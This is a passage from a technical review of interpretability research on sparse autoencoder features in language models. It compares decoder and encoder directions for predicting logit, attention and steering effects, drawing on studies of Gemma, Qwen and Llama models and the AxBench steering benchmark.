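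The test also covers only the minority of features with readable decoders, on one prompt each. It measures the absolute change in the logit, so it shows that the feature affects the logit lens's top token, but not that the feature promotes it.

Liu and Deng found that decoder directions can also predict effects that do not show up as tokens. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Each head multiplies the activation vector at each position by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how strongly the head attends from the first position to the second. Multiplying $d_i$ by the query and key matrices of a head in the next layer gives the feature's contribution to that head's queries and keys.

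They simulated attention between all pairs of features in the dictionary and selected two groups. Features in the first group directed more than 95% of their attention in some head to ten others. Features in the second group received, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attended to them most. Ablating a feature from the first group changed the attention from its own position more than ablating a control did in 93–100% of pairs. For the second group, they measured the attention received from later positions instead, and the figure was 88–98%.

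The typical effect was 43 to 2,161 times that of the control in the first group and 9 to 37 times in the second. These controls have the same weakness as the earlier ones. The absolute changes in the second group were small, with medians of at most 0.003 on a scale where 1 is all of a position's attention. However, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B met the criterion for the first group, so a decoder direction with no readable tokens may still be informative about the next layer.

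### When steering produces different tokens

Steering is a harder test because the model has to write text, and the later layers can transform the added direction. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), for example, steering with the decoder direction of a "January" feature makes the model write the digits of years, which often follow the word "January".

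Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how common such cases are, using 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each feature they took the top 20 tokens of the logit lens, a set we can call $\ell$, and computed two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens, $T$, that are also in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|} .$$

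The output score uses one steered run on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the highest-ranked token in $\ell$, let $r$ be that token's rank in the whole vocabulary and let $|V|$ be the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase that steering causes in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

In the first half of each model, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features in any layer scored high on both. A layer 8 feature whose top tokens included "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

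The logit lens reading, $W_U d_i$, was clear for both features, but only the second feature's reading matched what the model would write. For the "primary" feature, the later layers contributed most of the effect. Even features with high scores of both kinds often produced a word associated with their top token instead of the token itself. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" produced "lenses".

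Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. They generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in each. The average was 0.5–0.6 without selection and 1.1–1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Restricting the test to late layers, without selecting by score, raised the average only to about 0.8, so the score adds information beyond layer depth.

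These results are partly circular, since the output score and the success measure are both based on the same tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test because a language model rates the text on whether it contains a given concept, is fluent and follows the instructions. The table shows the average score for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. ReFT-r1 learns a direction from examples of each concept, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights.

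| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The improvement is nearly threefold or more over the original AxBench results, but only 1.9-fold for layer 20 and 1.2-fold for layer 31 over the unselected SAEs in the second row. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one SAE feature, so removing a feature also removes its concept. The selected SAEs may therefore have been tested on easier concepts than the other methods.

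Both scores use the tokens in $\ell$, which come from the decoder. The input score compares these tokens with activating text, so it depends on the encoder through the activations but never uses the encoder as a direction. The study therefore doesn't compare the encoder with the decoder. It does show that a readable decoder direction is a poor guide to steering in early layers, and that a single forward pass, which measures the effect of $J(x)$ on one prompt, can identify many of the features that won't work for steering.

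### The same feature in different contexts

If $J(x)$ varies, one prompt may not be representative. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, 2026) measured this variation by ablating the same feature in up to 64 contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. If $J$ were the same everywhere, all of a feature's changes would be parallel, however much $z_i$ varied.

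They applied SAEs with about 65,000 features to Gemma-2-2B's activations after layer 12, near the middle of the model. One group of features came from a test of factual recall, in which the model must name the country a city is in. The table includes every feature in this group that had a measurable effect in at least eight contexts.

| SAE | Features | One shared direction | A few shared dimensions | Other or no clear pattern |
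|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,632 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 729 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,214 |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features, or 0.2%, changed the logits in one consistent direction. The other group came from four tasks that require the model to use information in the prompt, such as finding an earlier copy of a word sequence and repeating the word that followed it. Of the 239 features selected for these tasks, three had effects in one consistent direction and another three had effects in a few shared dimensions.

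The second result makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and no fixed list of tokens could describe that effect. The model also relied on these features in a task where each prompt's examples link sets of trigger words to a label and the model has to give the right label for a new set. Ablating nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating nine other features that were similarly active cut it to 94% on average.

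The 0.2% figure exaggerates how unpredictable the effects are, because a feature must meet a strict threshold to be labeled as having one shared direction. A feature with a consistent average effect and some smaller, structured variation around it is counted as having a few shared dimensions instead. All the SAEs are at the same layer, about halfway through the model, and effects might be much more consistent at a late layer. The results also depend on the contexts, which come from a narrow set of tasks.

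These findings limit what any fixed direction can predict. They are not a reason to prefer the encoder direction $w_i$, because $J(x)$ varies with $x$ just as much whichever direction we multiply it by.

### Strength and combinations

According to the first-order formula, adding $c\,d_i$ should also change each logit in proportion to $c$, so positive and negative steering should have opposite effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that did not behave this way. It activated most strongly on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with its decoder direction at several strengths while asking the model about itself.

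| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became less common with steering in either direction. At +500 the model began to write about contemplation and introspection. The activation vector has an average length of about 1,577 here, so these interventions are large and it is unsurprising that a linear approximation fails. Much of the text was also poor, with only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

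In a cleaner example from Gemma-2-2B, subtracting 200 times a feature's decoder direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share in which the model wrote as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as usual. The feature's original label came from text that activated it, so this result is mainly evidence against using such text to predict effects. A check of 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switch of this kind, partly because Qwen's text tended to become incoherent before a switch could appear.

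The effect of suppressing several features together can be equally hard to predict from their decoder directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three Qwen features with nearly perpendicular decoders, all active on philosophical text. Suppressing any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they suppressed all three at once, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and quantities.

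To check whether the effect depended only on the size of the change, they compared interventions that changed the activation vector by about the same amount. The codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers when all three features were suppressed, in 1 of 90 when a single feature was suppressed twice as strongly, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other sets of three features, matched for overlap and total length, produced no such answers in 360 attempts, though they damaged the text in other ways. So the specific directions mattered, but testing them one at a time would have missed this effect.

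### What neighbouring decoders add

The other decoder directions in the dictionary might supply some of the information that a feature's own direction lacks. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number and closeness of a feature's neighbours predict how hard it is to steer with. For features related to refusing harmful requests, they found the smallest steering strength at which each raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

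Features with closer neighbours generally needed less strength. The rank correlation was strongest, at −0.55, for 73 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B it was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, but weak and not statistically significant at layer 24, close to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about −0.2 at both layers tested. In Qwen3-8B there was almost no correlation among the features that could reach the threshold.

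Even the strongest of these correlations leaves most of the variation unexplained, and a regression on the same measures predicted almost none of the variation in the actual strengths. The study covers only one behaviour, and its keyword test missed 42.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Khan and colleagues expect that better detection of refusals would strengthen the correlations.

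Their explanation is that adding one decoder direction also moves the activations along similar ones, which helps if the neighbours promote refusal too. But the language model does not contain the SAE, so steering with a given $d_i$ at a given strength would have the same effect if the dictionary had no other features. The neighbours are therefore better understood as a clue that $d_i$ lies in a part of the space that the model uses for refusal. In line with this, the neighbours of features that were easy to steer with were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average decoder of the selected refusal features.

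The first-order formula implies that features with very similar decoder directions should have similar effects for the same amount of steering, even if they are active on different text. Several existing methods steer with a weighted sum of many decoder directions. They choose the features by how differently they activate on good and bad examples. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) applied this idea by replacing some of the lower-ranked features with near neighbours of the best ones.

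The average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, which covered four methods, three tasks and two language models. The gains were usually small, with a median of about 1.2 percentage points and a maximum of 4.5. This is modest support for the idea that the decoder carries information about effects that activation statistics miss.

### Steering with the encoder and decoder at equal length

None of these experiments tests whether the decoder predicts or produces effects better than the encoder does. No published study seems to compare the results of steering or ablating along each vector at the same length.

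*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design to compare a direction built from SAE decoders with the raw difference between the average activations on two sets of text, using the same models, layers and strengths for both. In one model, only the decoder direction helped, and only at some strengths. In a second model, both helped, but the decoder direction was about 70% more effective. In a third, the decoder direction helped only at small strengths, and the raw difference did harm at every positive strength tested. By contrast, the difference of means scored higher than the SAE in the original AxBench results. We can't infer the encoder direction's effect from either comparison.

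A test that compares encoder and decoder interventions of equal length has to rescale the vectors, because vector lengths differ between SAEs. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 40 features from Llama Scope had decoder lengths between 0.87 and 2.14, unlike the fixed length in Gemma Scope. Encoder lengths can vary as well, so multiplying both vectors by the same number would not make the interventions equal in size.

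Suppose the experimenter rescales both vectors to length 1. If their cosine is $\cos\theta$, the encoder direction is

$$\hat{w}_i = \cos\theta\; \hat{d}_i + \sin\theta\; u ,$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the decoder direction $\hat{d}_i$. For a small step, steering with the encoder then has $\cos\theta$ times the effect of steering with the decoder, plus $\sin\theta$ times the effect of $u$. With Nanda's median cosine of 0.5, that is half of the decoder's effect plus 0.87 times whatever $u$ does. If $u$ consists mostly of leftover initial values in directions that the model ignores, encoder steering would be a weaker version of decoder steering, and doubling its strength would make the two match.

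If $u$ is there to cancel cross-talk, the result should be quite different. In the earlier example with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder for feature 1, rescaled to length 1, is

$$(0.8,\ -0.6) = 1.25\, d_1 - 0.75\, d_2 .$$

If the decoders are the true directions, a step of length 1 along the encoder adds 1.25 units of concept 1 and removes 0.75 units of concept 2, while the same step along the decoder adds 1 unit of concept 1 and leaves concept 2 unchanged. Someone who measured only concept 1 could conclude that the encoder is the better steering direction, so the test also has to measure related concepts, especially those that often occur with the target.

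The choice of measure could also decide the outcome in advance. Checking whether the feature becomes active would favour the encoder, because a step along the encoder raises the feature's own score more than any other step of the same length. Counting the top tokens of the decoder's logit lens would favour the decoder. A fairer test would use a concept whose answers the experimenter can check without the SAE, such as the first letter of a word or the country of a city.

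The same comparison works for ablation. The experimenter would subtract a vector of length $z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$ along the decoder, the encoder, $u$ or a random direction, and record the change in all the logits over many contexts. Only subtracting along the decoder is ordinary ablation, but all four subtractions would change the activation vector by the same amount. The random directions could follow Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who used 50 and checked that the changes in the activation vector were similar.

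Specific features that have absorbed a general concept should form a separate group in such a test, because the encoder direction could give the cleaner intervention for them even if the decoder direction does for most other features.
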